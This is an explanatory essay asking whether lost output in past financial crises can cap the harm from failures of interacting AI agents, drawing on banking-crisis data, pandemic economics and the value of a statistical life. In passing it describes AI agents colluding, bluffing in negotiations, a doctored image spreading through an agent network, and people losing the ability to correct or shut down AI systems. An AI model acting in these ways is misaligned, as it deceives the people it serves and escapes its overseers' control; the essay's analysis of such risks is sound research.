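# Whether lost output in past crises can bound the harm from AI catastrophe

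## The argument that past crises cap the harm from AI agents

Economists usually state the cost of a financial crisis as lost output, measured in gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the final goods and services an economy produces in a period. The loss is the gap between actual GDP and the GDP expected from the earlier trend, added up over a stated number of years. Researchers who study large populations of interacting AI systems often compare the ways these systems might fail together with the banking crisis of 2008. If the failures are alike, the costs may be too, and the worst crises on record would give a rough ceiling for the harm that AI systems could do by failing together. Whether such a ceiling is informative about deaths, or about a permanent loss of human control, depends on which harms are counted in lost output.

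### Agents, emergent failures and systemic crises

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools, accounts or other systems. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a loop in which a language model plans how to make progress, acts on its environment, observes the outcome and starts again. Software around the model turns its text into actions and feeds the results back. A coding assistant that edits a program, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again is an agent, but a chatbot that answers one question and stops is not.

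Two or more agents form a multi-agent system when the behaviour of one can depend on the behaviour of another, whether through messages, a shared folder or a market price. An emergent failure is harm that arises from this interaction and need not be traceable to a fault in any one agent. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, give the simple example of a market game in which learning algorithms settled on collusive prices using only price data that all of them could see, though no individual algorithm was faulty.

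A systemic crisis is a failure that spreads through a whole system because its parts depend on one another. The standard example is the 2008 financial crisis. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), no single bank's decision caused it; many institutions made individually reasonable choices that together threatened the entire financial system. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) traces the term "systemic risk" to finance, where it means the possible collapse of a whole financial system or market. The paper applies the term to AI systems whose misbehaviour could harm the values, assets or goods of a large part of society, and its opening example is a blackout across an electricity grid that AI systems run. People count financial damage in money, but the term now also covers harm that they may have to count in other ways.

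### The argument in four steps

With these notions in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. Emergent failures of AI agents resemble past systemic crises.
2. The worst past systemic crises cost at most some amount of output.
3. So emergent failures of AI agents will cost at most about that much.
4. That amount is far below an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent destruction of most of humanity's long-term potential.

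Conclusion: interaction among agents adds little to catastrophic risk.

This argument is a reconstruction. Parts of it have been published separately and for different purposes, but nobody appears to have published the whole. It still deserves a careful statement because the idea is a natural one. It replaces speculation about unprecedented events with a figure from the historical record, as an insurer or a finance ministry would want to do.

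The argument uses "cost" in two senses. In the second premise it means lost GDP, but by the fourth it has to cover whatever makes an existential catastrophe bad. The conclusion also shifts from "existential" to "catastrophic", a smaller problem. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and existential when humanity could never recover its full potential. An event can fall well short of the existential level and still kill hundreds of millions of people. The conclusion therefore also requires the output figure to be small compared with disasters of that size, which the fourth premise does not establish.

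### Why agent failures look like financial crises

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, makes the fullest case for the first premise. It sorts failures by what the agents want and what their deployers want from the system. Agents miscoordinate when they share a goal but fail to cooperate. They conflict when they have different goals and fail to cooperate, in cases ranging from social dilemmas to extortion and war. They collude when they cooperate where people want them to compete, as in a market. The report also lists seven risk factors that can cause these failures, largely regardless of the agents' precise incentives.

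| Risk factor | How it does damage | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Private information leads to miscoordination, deception or conflict | Two bargaining agents bluff, and a deal that suited both sides collapses |
| Network effects | A small change in some agents or links alters the behaviour of the whole group | GPT-3.5 rewrote 100 news articles repeatedly; correct answers to factual questions about them fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite |
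| Selection pressures | Training and competition favour undesirable behaviour | Users keep the more aggressive negotiator |
| Destabilising dynamics | Systems that adapt to one another enter feedback loops | The flash crash of 2010 |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make credible promises, or can make credible threats | An agent bound to carry out a threat cannot back down |
| Emergent agency | Harmless systems combine into something with new goals or capabilities | Several agents together can do what no one of them could |
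| Multi-agent security | Interaction opens new routes of attack | One doctored image could compromise a simulated network of up to a million agents in a number of steps that grows only logarithmically with the network |

Two of these factors account for most of the resemblance to banking. Hammond and colleagues discuss homogeneity under network effects. Because frontier models are expensive to build, a small number of similar models may underlie a very large number of agents, which would share the same blind spots and security holes. Reid and colleagues make the same point about copies of a single agent, which all have the same flaws, unlike a workforce of employees who think independently. Banks that all hold the same asset are in a comparable position.

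The flash crash is the argument's example of destabilising dynamics. On 6 May 2010 the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, with trading volume almost eight times what it had been at the same hour the day before. Later research concluded that high-frequency trading algorithms did not cause the crash but worsened it by exploiting temporary imbalances. The crash is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) points out that these algorithms were not AI agents, but that agents would probably have more flexible ways to exploit such a moment. The trillion dollars was also a fall in the value of shares rather than lost output.

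Two Federal Reserve economists have gone furthest in carrying the mathematics of banking across. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary paper that gives only their own views, start from the formula that banks use for a loan:

expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure at default

They turn it into a formula for an agent:

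expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity of the harm × blast radius

Nagaraj and Lee then consider many agents running on one underlying model. If the agents' faults were independent, a larger fleet would spread the risk, as a larger loan book does. But a fault in the shared model affects every agent at once, and they prove that the expected shortfall (the average loss across the worst cases) has a fixed floor, however large the fleet grows. Their numbers are illustrative, and they call calibration to real deployments the central open problem.

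The analogy also breaks down within their own paper, where they find no counterpart for agents to the capital that a bank sets aside against losses. They prove that when harm is irreversible, and assuming review cannot intercept the irreversible action, neither detection nor reversal can substitute for prevention. Their risk measure for a single agent returns the set of safeguards that would make the agent acceptable, rather than a sum of money.

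The literature gives real support to the idea that AI agent failures would start and spread like past crises, but much less to the idea that they would destroy similar things. Hammond and colleagues mention agents that already trade million-dollar assets and agents that recommend actions to commanders in battle. They expect agents to be used next in energy management and transport networks.

### AI inside a financial crisis

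The likeness should be closest in finance, for which Danielsson and Uthemann offer an explicit model. Each investor, human or AI, chooses whether to stay or to run, which means selling assets or withdrawing funding. The financial system has a strength θ, and a crisis occurs when the share of investors who run reaches θ. Running has a payoff of zero. Staying costs c and brings in b if there is no crisis, so its payoff is b − c without a crisis and −c in one.

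The tipping point follows from what an investor on the fence believes. That investor regards every possible share of runners, from none to all, as equally likely. The chance that the share stays below θ is then simply θ, staying is worth bθ − c, and the investor is indifferent when this equals zero:

θ* = c/b

A system weaker than θ* suffers a run. Now suppose that AI investors always get out when they try to, while humans, being slower, succeed only with probability p. If AI investors make up a share μ of the market, the tipping point becomes

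θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ]

which rises as μ rises. Take c/b = 0.5 and p = 0.6, purely for illustration. With no AI investors the tipping point is 0.30, and with half the market run by AI it is 0.40. A system of strength 0.35 survives in the first market and collapses in the second, although nothing about its fundamentals has changed.

Speed is one of three mechanisms in the paper. The second is that AI investors read the state of the market more precisely, which doesn't move the tipping point but means that either nearly everyone stays or nearly everyone runs. The third is that they draw on similar data and similar model designs, so they can coordinate on a run without communicating. Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that AI will probably calm small disturbances and make the rare large ones worse, with crises that used to unfold over days or weeks taking minutes or hours. They argue that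 central banks could prevent some of these runs with emergency lending that starts automatically once prices fall by a set amount.

This is good evidence for the first premise of the bounding argument, since AI works here through the weaknesses that Danielsson and Uthemann find behind financial crises for centuries: excessive leverage, the rush for liquidity under stress, and opacity. But it raises a problem for the third premise, because if AI makes crises more severe than those in the record, the record does not cap even lost output. The model can't be used to estimate how far the next crisis might exceed the record, because it includes investors' payoffs but not GDP. A supporter of the argument could double or triple the bound as a safety margin and leave the reasoning otherwise unchanged.

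### From the cost of past crises to the cost of AI failures

The closest published statement of the second and third premises is in a set of lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence* (Danielsson, 2026). Danielsson observes that firms contain most cyber attacks, and that the worrying case is the rare attack that sets off a financial crisis. He writes that such an attack "inherits the output losses of a crisis", which run to trillions of dollars. He therefore applies the losses from past crises to a new kind of trigger, but only to cyber attacks that do their damage through the financial system. He offers the trillions as a measure of how bad the harm could get and does not suggest that they are a maximum.

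In the same slides, Danielsson warns that when the system absorbs an attack, this does not show that attacks of that size are always manageable, because the same attack would amplify a liquidity crisis if it came during one. He advises looking at the state of the system rather than the size of the shock. A ceiling based on past losses has the same weakness, since those losses occurred when AI agents controlled very little.

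*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) goes beyond cyber attacks and uses a past slump to estimate the cost of an AI scenario. World GDP fell by about 15% in the first three years of the Great Depression. The same percentage of 2025 world GDP, $111.3 trillion, is about $16.7 trillion, which suggests the scale a bound might have. This is again an estimate for one scenario, not a maximum, so the claim that past losses cap future ones still comes only from this reconstruction of the argument.

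### What to grant and what to test

The first premise is open to challenge. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies for their picture of the market in mid-2026, they had yet to see any that deliberately connected different agents across multiple business functions through explicit protocols, and in the tightly limited customer-facing systems often only one agent was active at a time. The dense networks that would make a population of agents behave like a banking system mostly do not exist yet, so nobody has seen how one fails. It is still worth granting the premise for the sake of argument. Suppose agent failures do start and spread as banking crises do, and suppose even that they cost no more output. The question that remains is how much harm an event can do while staying under an output bound, and five kinds of harm put it to the test:

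- Deaths: the failure or its after-effects kill people, in the extreme case everyone.
- Destroyed physical capacity: the economy loses plant, infrastructure and equipment from which it produces output.
- Foreclosed options: courses of action that were open before the event are no longer open after it, in the worst case irreversibly.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down one or more AI systems.
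- Disempowerment: people lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, whether or not they remain materially well off.

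## What an output-loss figure measures

The second premise of the bounding argument needs a figure for the largest loss a systemic crisis has caused. An obvious source is *Systemic Banking Crises Database* (Laeven and Valencia, 2026), from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). It lists 164 banking crises between 1970 and 2025, including borderline cases, and gives an output loss for most of them.

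An episode normally qualifies for the list if a banking system shows serious distress, such as runs or heavy losses, and the government responds with at least three of six strong measures, which include nationalising banks, guaranteeing their debts and freezing deposits. The list omits the 2023 failures of Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse because the authorities stopped both before they spread. It therefore covers only crises that the authorities failed to contain early, and the losses are those that remained after governments intervened.

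### From a banking crisis to a percentage

For a crisis that starts in year T, the calculation has five steps.

1. Take the country's real GDP, meaning GDP with inflation removed, for up to 20 years before T. The method needs at least four.
2. Fit a smooth trend to the logarithm of that series. Laeven and Valencia use the Hodrick–Prescott filter, a standard formula that trades closeness to the data against abrupt changes in slope.
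3. Extend the trend past the start of the crisis at its earlier growth rate.
4. In each year from T to T+3, subtract actual GDP from trend GDP.
5. Add the four differences and divide by one year's trend GDP.

Write Y for actual GDP and Y* for trend GDP. Then:

output loss (%) = 100 × [(Y*−Y in year T) + (Y*−Y in T+1) + (Y*−Y in T+2) + (Y*−Y in T+3)] ÷ one year's Y*

A loss of 30% means that over four years the country went without goods and services worth 30% of what it would normally have produced in one year. This is different from the economy shrinking by 30%.

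The median loss is 31.75% in high-income countries and 10.80% in low- and middle-income ones. Laeven and Valencia suggest that richer countries lose more because their financial systems are larger and deeper, so a breakdown does more damage to the rest of the economy. Losses vary widely around these medians. The database lists losses from the 2007–08 crisis of 30.0% for the United States, 25.3% for the United Kingdom, 107.7% for Ireland and 0.0% for Switzerland. The largest loss in the database is 143.4%, for Kuwait's 1982 crisis.

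About forty crises have a loss of zero and none has a negative loss, so the table evidently counts a country that stayed above its trend as having lost nothing. A zero is more likely for a country that was already stagnating, because its trend is low. Other crises have no figure, many of them in new states without a run of earlier years to fit a trend to. The
crises without a figure include those in Georgia and Liberia in 1991, when both countries were in civil wars, so the method gives no number for some of the places where the damage may have been worst.

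Laeven and Valencia also warn that these losses occurred around a crisis and may not have been caused by the banks alone. Most of the 13 episodes they added in this edition began with shocks outside finance, often the fall in oil prices from late 2014, so Azerbaijan's loss of 90.5% and Equatorial Guinea's of 121.8% reflect cheap oil as well as bad loans. Lebanon's loss of 133.5% covers 2019 to 2022, which includes the pandemic.

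Their other caveat weakens the bounding argument more. The size of the loss is sensitive to how the trend is calculated, although in earlier work they found that the ranking of crises was robust to a change in the sample years. They conclude that the measure is mainly suited to comparing crises. An output bound requires the size of the loss, which they trust less than the ranking.

### Two crises that both cost 30%

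The formula counts only four years of losses, so it can give the same figure for an economy that recovers and one that never does. Suppose that one country's GDP falls short of trend by 15% in the first year, 10% in the second, 5% in the third and nothing in the fourth. Its output loss is 15 + 10 + 5 + 0 = 30%. A second country's GDP drops 7.5% below its old trend and stays there, growing as fast as before but from a lower base. Its output loss is also 4 × 7.5 = 30%, even though it keeps losing output after the fourth year.

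Comparing them properly means counting the later years too, and for that economists use a discount rate, the yearly rate at which they mark down a future loss to set it against a present one. At a discount rate of 5%, losing $105 next year counts the same as losing $100 today. Growth works in the other direction, since 7.5% of a larger economy is a larger sum. If the permanent shortfall is a share δ of GDP, the economy grows at rate g and the discount rate is r, then the shortfall t years from now is worth δ × e^((g − r)t) of today's GDP. Adding this up over all future years gives

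present value of a permanent loss = δ ÷ (r − g)

as long as r is greater than g. With a discount rate 5 points above growth, the second country's loss is 7.5 ÷ 0.05 = 150% of a year's GDP. With a gap of 2.5 points it is 300%. The table below gives the value of the same permanent shortfall under other windows.

| Years counted | Discount rate 5 points above growth | 2.5 points above growth | Equal to growth |
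|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 27% | 29% | 30% |
| 10 | 59% | 66% | 75% |
| 30 | 117% | 158% | 225% |
| For ever | 150% | 300% | No limit |

The first country's loss is about 28% to 30% of a year's GDP in every cell, because it has no losses in later years to count. The discount rate has little effect on the second country's loss over four years but a large effect over thirty. In the bottom right-hand cell, the sum grows without limit, because a permanent loss of any size has no finite value if the discount rate is no higher than the growth rate.

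### Published costs of the 2008 crisis

Published estimates differ for these reasons. In *The $100 Billion Question*, a speech he gave as the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, Haldane (2010) began with the narrowest measure, the cost of the bailout to US taxpayers. This would be about $100 billion, under 1% of US GDP. He then estimated that world GDP in 2009 was about 6.5% lower than it would have been without the crisis, a loss of $4 trillion in that year alone, and that British GDP was about 10% lower.

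The total loss from those shortfalls depended on how much of them would be permanent. Haldane calculated it for a quarter, a half and all of them, using a discount rate of 5% and trend growth of 3%, assumptions he called somewhat arbitrary. Because the discount rate exceeds growth by only 2 points, each percentage point of output lost permanently is worth roughly half a year's GDP. He estimated the loss at 90% to 350% of a year's GDP for the world, or $60 trillion to $200 trillion, and 130% to 520% for the UK. Laeven and Valencia's UK figure is 25.3%, so Haldane's estimates for the same crisis are 5 to 20 times as large.

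The largest spread in estimates for crises in general comes from the Basel Committee's *An assessment of the long-term economic impact of stronger capital and liquidity* (2010). The committee, a group of bank supervisors, wanted to know whether the benefits of stricter rules justified their costs. It grouped earlier studies by whether they allowed for permanent effects after a crisis. The median loss was 19% of pre-crisis GDP in studies that did not and 158% in those that did, which corresponds to a permanent gap of 7.5%. Across all comparable studies the median was 63%. The committee discounted at 5%, and the 158% figure matches the worked example almost exactly: 7.5 ÷ 0.05 is 150, and counting the first year's loss in full brings it to about 158.

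In *How Bad Was It?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas paper, Atkinson, Luttrell and Rosenblum (2013) estimated the US loss at 40% to 90% of 2007 output, or $6 trillion to $14 trillion. They counted the shortfall until GDP was projected to return to trend in their model, in about 2021. The US figure in the IMF database is 30.0%, but it covers only 2007 to 2010. According to Atkinson and colleagues, US output had made up none of its shortfall from trend five years after the crisis began.

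Their sensitivity tests separate the effect of the assumed trend from that of the discount rate. Assuming that GDP per person would have kept growing at 2.1% a year gives a loss of 90%. Switching to GDP per working-age adult, which allows for an ageing population, lowers the loss to 72%, and using a trend built from the Congressional Budget Office's estimates of potential output lowers it to 51%. If high oil prices would have caused a mild recession anyway, the 51% falls to 39%. Changing the discount rate from their preferred 3.5% has less effect, because the model forces output back to trend. The range is 47% to 112% with no discounting and 33% to 74% at a rate of 7%. When they used professional forecasters' slower growth instead of the model's return to trend, the loss up to 2023 alone rose to between 65% and 165%.

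| Estimate | Crisis | Cost, % of one year's GDP | Years counted | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laeven and Valencia | US, 2007 | 30 | Four | None |
| Laeven and Valencia | UK, 2007 | 25 | Four | None |
| Atkinson and colleagues | US, 2007–09 | 40–90 | Until output returns to trend | 3.5% |
| Haldane | UK, 2007–09 | 130–520 | All future years | 5%, with growth of 3% |
| Haldane | World, 2007–09 | 90–350 | All future years | 5%, with growth of 3% |
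| Basel Committee | Median study, temporary loss | 19 | Until the crisis ends | 5% |
| Basel Committee | Median study, permanent loss | 158 | All future years | 5% |

These economists chose to err on the low side. Atkinson and colleagues call their main estimate conservative, meaning low, and the Basel Committee, citing the uncertainty, gave less weight to the 158% figure than to the smaller ones. That makes sense when arguing that crises are costly enough to justify regulation, because the argument then holds even on modest figures, but an estimate meant as an upper limit should err high.

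The Basel Committee lists several reasons the estimates may be too high. The trend before a crisis may include a boom that could not have lasted, and other shocks may have caused part of the shortfall. Haldane conceded that output losses could overstate the damage done by banks, since borrowers also play a part in reckless lending. But the committee also notes that governments intervened on a large scale in these crises, which would probably have cost significantly more otherwise. Anyone who uses the figures as a bound is therefore assuming that someone will be able to mount a rescue next time.

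### Do economies return to trend?

If economies always caught up with their old growth path, the low estimates would be roughly right and the choice of window would matter little. But the Basel Committee explains that to catch up, an economy must grow faster than trend for a while. A crisis can prevent this if people lose skills while out of work, if lenders and firms stay wary of risk, or if higher public debt leads to higher taxes.

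The best-known evidence that economies tend not to catch up comes from Cerra and Saxena (2008), in *Growth Dynamics*. They estimated how growth responds to its own past values and to the onset of a crisis, then used the estimates to project the level of output in later years. They found no significant rebound after financial crises and a partial one after civil wars. In *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions*, Cerra and Saxena (2018) reported that their earlier work, which covered 190 countries, had found lasting losses of 5% of output after a balance of payments crisis, 10% after a banking crisis and 15% when both occurred together. By then they had used newer data to extend the finding to every type of recession.

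A method that feeds each year's estimate into the next can compound a small error into a large one. In *Is Economic Recovery a Myth?*, Teulings and Zubanov showed that results of this kind are highly sensitive to mistakes in the assumed growth process. They instead estimated the loss at each later date directly, and corrected a bias that arises when this direct method allows for fixed differences between countries. For 99 countries between 1974 and 2001, they still found that an average banking crisis reduced GDP by around 10%, with little sign of recovery. This is decent evidence for the original figure, since they reached it again with a method meant to avoid the earlier one's weakness.

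Some studies find smaller losses. Atkinson and colleagues cite Papell and Prodan, who found that output does return to its old path, on average nine years after a financial crisis begins. They also cite Furceri and Mourougane, who found that past crises lowered potential output permanently but by only 1.5% to 2.4%. Even these smaller losses would extend beyond a four-year window. A nine-year recovery is less than half over when the window closes, and a permanent loss of 2% is worth 40% of a year's GDP at a discount rate 5 points above growth.

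It is harder to decide what baseline to measure a lasting shortfall against. Chen, Mrkaic and Nabar (2019), in *The Global Economic Recovery 10 Years After the 2008 Financial Crisis*, found that output losses persisted whether or not a country had suffered a banking crisis in 2007–08, with sluggish investment as a main channel. The crisis may have spread through trade and confidence to countries with sound banks, or growth might have slowed anyway, in which case the old trend was the wrong baseline. The trend would also be a poor baseline if it simply extended a boom. Cerra and Saxena found over-optimism about growth ahead of financial crises, but they later reported that countries do not typically have growth booms before crises and recessions, which counts against that idea. Cerra and Saxena (2017) argue that the "output gap", the distance between actual and potential output, can be ill-conceived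 and poorly measured if recessions shift the trend.

On balance the evidence favours lasting output losses after banking crises, but their size and how much of them the banks caused are much less certain. No measurement window is therefore neutral, because a short one misses most of a permanent loss, while a long one makes the estimate depend on a guess about what GDP would have been decades later without the crisis, and on every other shock in the meantime.

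### What GDP leaves out

The disagreement so far has been about how to add up GDP. A separate problem is that GDP measures production, and people can be much worse off while production holds steady. Because of how it works, the measure leaves out four things.

GDP measures what is produced in a period, so it registers a loss of wealth only when the loss affects production. This applies both to a fall in house prices, which may lead people to spend less, and to the destruction of plant and infrastructure. Atkinson and colleagues report that US household net worth fell by $16 trillion, or 24%, between the third quarter of 2007 and the first quarter of 2009. They regard net worth as a poor guide to how much worse off people are, because it omits future wages. They tried instead to infer the fall in total wealth from household consumption, on the theory that people spend according to what they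 expect to earn over a lifetime. Consumption of services and non-durable goods had dropped 8.4% below its previous path. This implies a loss of $30.2 trillion, or about 190% of a year's output, at an interest rate of 3.5%, and about half as much at 7%. The larger figure may exaggerate how far households' expectations fell, since some may have cut back because they could no longer borrow.

An output-loss figure does not depend on who bears the loss. If the poorest tenth of households receive 3% of a country's income, a crisis that wipes out all of their income has the same output loss as one that costs every household 3% of its income. Real crises usually concentrate harm through unemployment, and lost wages are only part of that harm. Atkinson and colleagues cite a US survey analysis by Helliwell and Huang, who found that when unemployment rises by one percentage point, the well-being of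 the unemployed as a group falls by five times as much as their lost income alone would explain. The total effect on people who kept their jobs was ten times that of the lost income. Atkinson and colleagues admit that surveys of this kind are hard to interpret, but the effect would have to be very badly overstated for lost output to be the whole cost.

GDP mostly excludes unpaid work, so it counts a nanny's wages but not a parent's care for the same child. If a parent loses their job in a slump and the household dismisses the nanny, GDP falls by both wages. This overstates the family's loss, because the child is still looked after. Lost output understates the harm when people keep their paid jobs and also take on nursing or repairs that they used to buy, because GDP doesn't count the extra hours.

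Output loss does not measure who decides what the economy produces, because GDP values a good at its price, whoever ordered it. If a steelworks stops supplying firms that build houses and starts supplying a government that builds prisons, at the same price and in the same quantity, GDP does not change. The people who lived under the first arrangement may care a great deal about the change, but output loss would not reflect it even if it were permanent and covered the entire economy.

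A better estimate of the trend, or a longer window, would not fill any of these gaps.

### How far the bound moves

Even for harm that does pass through GDP, the bound depends on the choice of time window and discount rate. Applying the median loss in high-income countries, 31.75%, to the world GDP of $111.3 trillion that *The Loss of Control Playbook* used gives a loss of about $35 trillion over four years. If the average yearly shortfall behind that figure, just under 8%, never closes, the loss is $177 trillion with a discount rate 5 percentage points above growth and $353 trillion with a rate 2.5 points above growth. The largest of these sums is ten times the smallest, although the first four years of the crisis are the same in each case. Starting from the worst entry in the database instead of the median would multiply each sum by about four and a half.

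The playbook's own Depression-based figure of $16.7 trillion measures how far yearly output had fallen by the end of a three-year slide, not the total output lost during it. If GDP had been 5% down in the first year, 10% in the second and 15% in the third, the total loss would be 30% of a year's GDP, or about $33 trillion, without counting losses during the recovery or any growth that would otherwise have occurred.

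Counting four years of lost output without discounting is a reasonable way to rank past crises, but it excludes most of any lasting loss. That makes it close to the most favourable choice for someone who wants to use the figure as a ceiling on harm. The record of banking crises gives good reason to think that many losses do last, so a defensible bound on lost output would have to count all future years and use a low discount rate. The bound would then be several years' worth of GDP rather than a third of one year's. If the discount rate is no higher than the growth rate, the total for a permanent loss has no upper bound.

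## Deaths, and whether extinction can be priced

A death affects GDP only through the work the dead person would have done and the work other people stop doing because of whatever killed them. Two pandemics with good records show that deaths and lost output are only loosely connected.

### Influenza and Covid-19

Barro, Ursúa and Weng (2020), in *The Coronavirus and the Great Influenza Pandemic*, estimated that influenza killed 40 million people between 1918 and 1920, or 2.1% of the world's population. They related yearly growth in GDP per head in 42 countries from 1901 to 1929 to each country's death rates from influenza and from combat in the First World War. They included combat deaths to separate the war's effect, since the pandemic's worst year was also the last year of the war. For each 1% of the population that influenza killed, GDP per head fell by about 3%, which at the world's death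 rate means a fall of about 6% in a typical country. They compare this fall to the recession of 2008–09.

The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that allows a fall of anywhere from about 1% to 11.5%, and their data don't show whether the loss was temporary or permanent. If the 6% estimate is right, then with 2.1% fewer people as well, total GDP would have been about 8% lower. That is close to the average annual shortfall in the median banking crisis in a high-income country. An event could therefore reduce output about as much as an ordinary banking crisis while killing one person in fifty, which Barro and colleagues put at around 150 million people in the world of 2020.

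Lost output is a poor guide even to which of two disasters killed more people. In the United States, influenza killed 0.52% of the population and, on the same estimates, lowered GDP by 1.5%. Covid-19 killed a smaller share, about 0.3%, but lowered GDP by nearly 4%, according to the Stanford economist Charles Jones in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). Much of the Covid loss arose because people stayed away from shops, offices and airports to avoid infection, so the lost output partly resulted from efforts to prevent deaths. A country that took no precautions might have lost less output but more people.

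Barro and colleagues offered influenza as a plausible worst case for Covid-19, which is the same reasoning as using past crises to bound the harm from AI agents. But they gave separate upper limits for deaths and lost GDP, and didn't try to derive the limit on deaths from the one on GDP.

### Why GDP per head can rise after mass death

An epidemic leaves land, buildings and machines intact, so each survivor has more of them to work with. A standard textbook formula makes output depend on capital K and labour L:

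Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

If half the population dies and capital stays the same, output falls to 0.5^(2/3), or 63%, of its old level. Half as many people now share that output, so GDP per head is 26% higher. It rises even more if most of the dead had retired, because production hardly changes while fewer people share it.

Influenza did not raise GDP per head in the short run. It killed an unusual number of healthy young adults, which Barro and colleagues expect to do more economic damage than the same death rate among the old and very young. The formula also leaves out the disruption of an epidemic, so it understates the immediate loss. Still, it gives some idea of what an output bound could allow. A 37% shortfall lasting four years totals 148% of a year's GDP, about the same as Kuwait's loss, the largest in the IMF's database.

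If everyone died at the start of the four-year window, GDP would be zero throughout, and the IMF's formula would give a loss of roughly 400%. This would exceed the output bound, so if the bound held, it would rule out extinction at the start of the window. But a scale on which human extinction is less than three times as bad as a banking crisis in Kuwait plainly leaves out most of what is bad about extinction.

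### The value of a statistical life

Someone who wants to keep the dollar bound could reply that governments routinely put dollar values on deaths, so we could convert every harm to dollars and add it to the lost output. A dollar ceiling would then cover all the harm.

The usual tool for pricing deaths is the value of a statistical life, which takes what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying and scales it up to one death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their own risk by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The value of a statistical life is then $10 million, but this doesn't mean that anyone would accept certain death for that amount.

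Danial Lashkari of the New York Fed sets out the formula in slides on Jones's paper (Lashkari (2023), in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, whose printed date is two years too early). Let π be the chance of death, w a person's wealth and u(w) the benefit of being alive with that wealth, counting death as zero. The person is equally well off with any combination of risk and wealth that keeps (1 − π) × u(w) the same. For a small risk, this gives

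value of a statistical life = u(w) ÷ u′(w)

where u′(w) is the benefit of one more dollar. Rich people get less from an extra dollar, so they will pay more of them for safety.

US agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million or more. Jones calculates that, at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person (1% × $10 million), which is more than a year of US GDP per head, about $85,000. The same multiplication for Covid's 0.3% risk of death gives $30,000, or about 35% of a year's GDP per head, compared with the 4% that the economy lost.

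That product is probably too high, because Covid mostly killed older people, who had fewer years left. In 2020, Jones, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow found that society would have been willing to give up 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44%. Scaled down to a rate of 0.3%, this is about 19% of GDP, still nearly five times the lost output. Lost output is therefore a small part of the total once deaths are converted to dollars, even for a disease that killed less than 1% of the population.

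### Pricing extinction

Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, applied the same method to everyone at once in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). According to Jones's summary, he used the value of life to argue that people should be willing to pay a lot to avoid existential risks.

Jones's own model asks how much of its GDP a selfish society should spend to make extinction by AI less likely. In his baseline, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of a decade. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. An average American's remaining life is worth about 180 years of consumption today, or about 120 years' worth once Jones allows for discounting and for the decade that will have passed. A rough solution is

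share of GDP to spend each year ≈ (0.5 × 1% × 120) − 1 ÷ (0.5 × 10) = 0.60 − 0.20 = 40%

The first term is the value of eliminating the removable risk, and the second is a deduction because spending only partly works. The exact answer is 15.8%. The rough version is so much higher partly because it ignores that people who give up 40% of their income will value the rest more. Jones also solved the model 10 million times with random values for the uncertain inputs. The average was 8.1% of GDP a year, although a third of the runs gave zero, typically because the risk was tiny or spending barely reduced it.

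This is a good argument for spending money to reduce small risks of extinction, and it doesn't depend on unusual ethical assumptions. It is much weaker as a way to price extinction itself, for reasons that apply to any such price.

Evidence on the value of life comes from small risks, such as those of a slightly more dangerous job. If that evidence is extended in a straight line, a person would pay $1 million to avoid a 10% chance of death and $10 million to avoid certain death, which is more than most people will ever own. Any other way of extending it requires an assumption about how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, shows how much the acceptable risk of extinction depends on that assumption. He imagines an AI that raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use. He sets the value of a year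 of life at six times yearly consumption, the American figure, and varies only γ, which is higher when extra consumption loses its value faster. Changing γ therefore doesn't change what Americans would pay today to avoid a small risk, but it does change how long the AI should run. With γ = 1, the best policy is to run it for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption, while with γ = 2, the best policy is to stop after four and a half years, at a risk of 4%.

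Other evidence doesn't resolve the disagreement. Lashkari cites estimates of how the value of life rises with income, which imply a γ of only about 0.3 to 0.8. With any γ in that range and the same 1% yearly risk, stopping is never the best choice under Jones's equations, however likely extinction becomes. But when Jones sets γ to 2 and fits the model to the average American, a life on less than a seventh of average American consumption, about $5,700 a year, counts as worse than death. Billions of people live on less than that and plainly want to go on living.

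Wealth also limits what people can pay. Someone who would give up everything to avoid a 30% chance of death has nothing more to offer to avoid certain death, so willingness to pay stops rising while the harm continues to grow. Because poorer people can pay less, a failure that killed a million people in a poor country would have a lower dollar total than one that killed a million in a rich country.

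Jones's baseline gives no weight to people who would have been born later. When he adds one future generation, as large as the present population and with each life worth twice an average American's remaining life, the recommended spending rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. He can't infer from what people pay for safer cars whether to add one generation, a thousand or none. Lashkari asks whether human extinction is the same thing as the death of all individuals, and anyone who defines existential catastrophe by humanity's lost potential will say that it isn't.

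The figures used so far are enough to produce a wide range of prices for extinction. The table assumes world GDP of $111.3 trillion and a population of 8 billion.

| Way of pricing extinction | Price, in years of world GDP |
|---|---|
| Output missing over four years | 4 |
| All future output, discount rate 5 points above growth | 20 |
| All future output, discount rate 2.5 points above growth | 40 |
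| Everyone alive, at the American ratio of life value to GDP per head | About 120 |
| Everyone alive, at $10 million each | About 720 |
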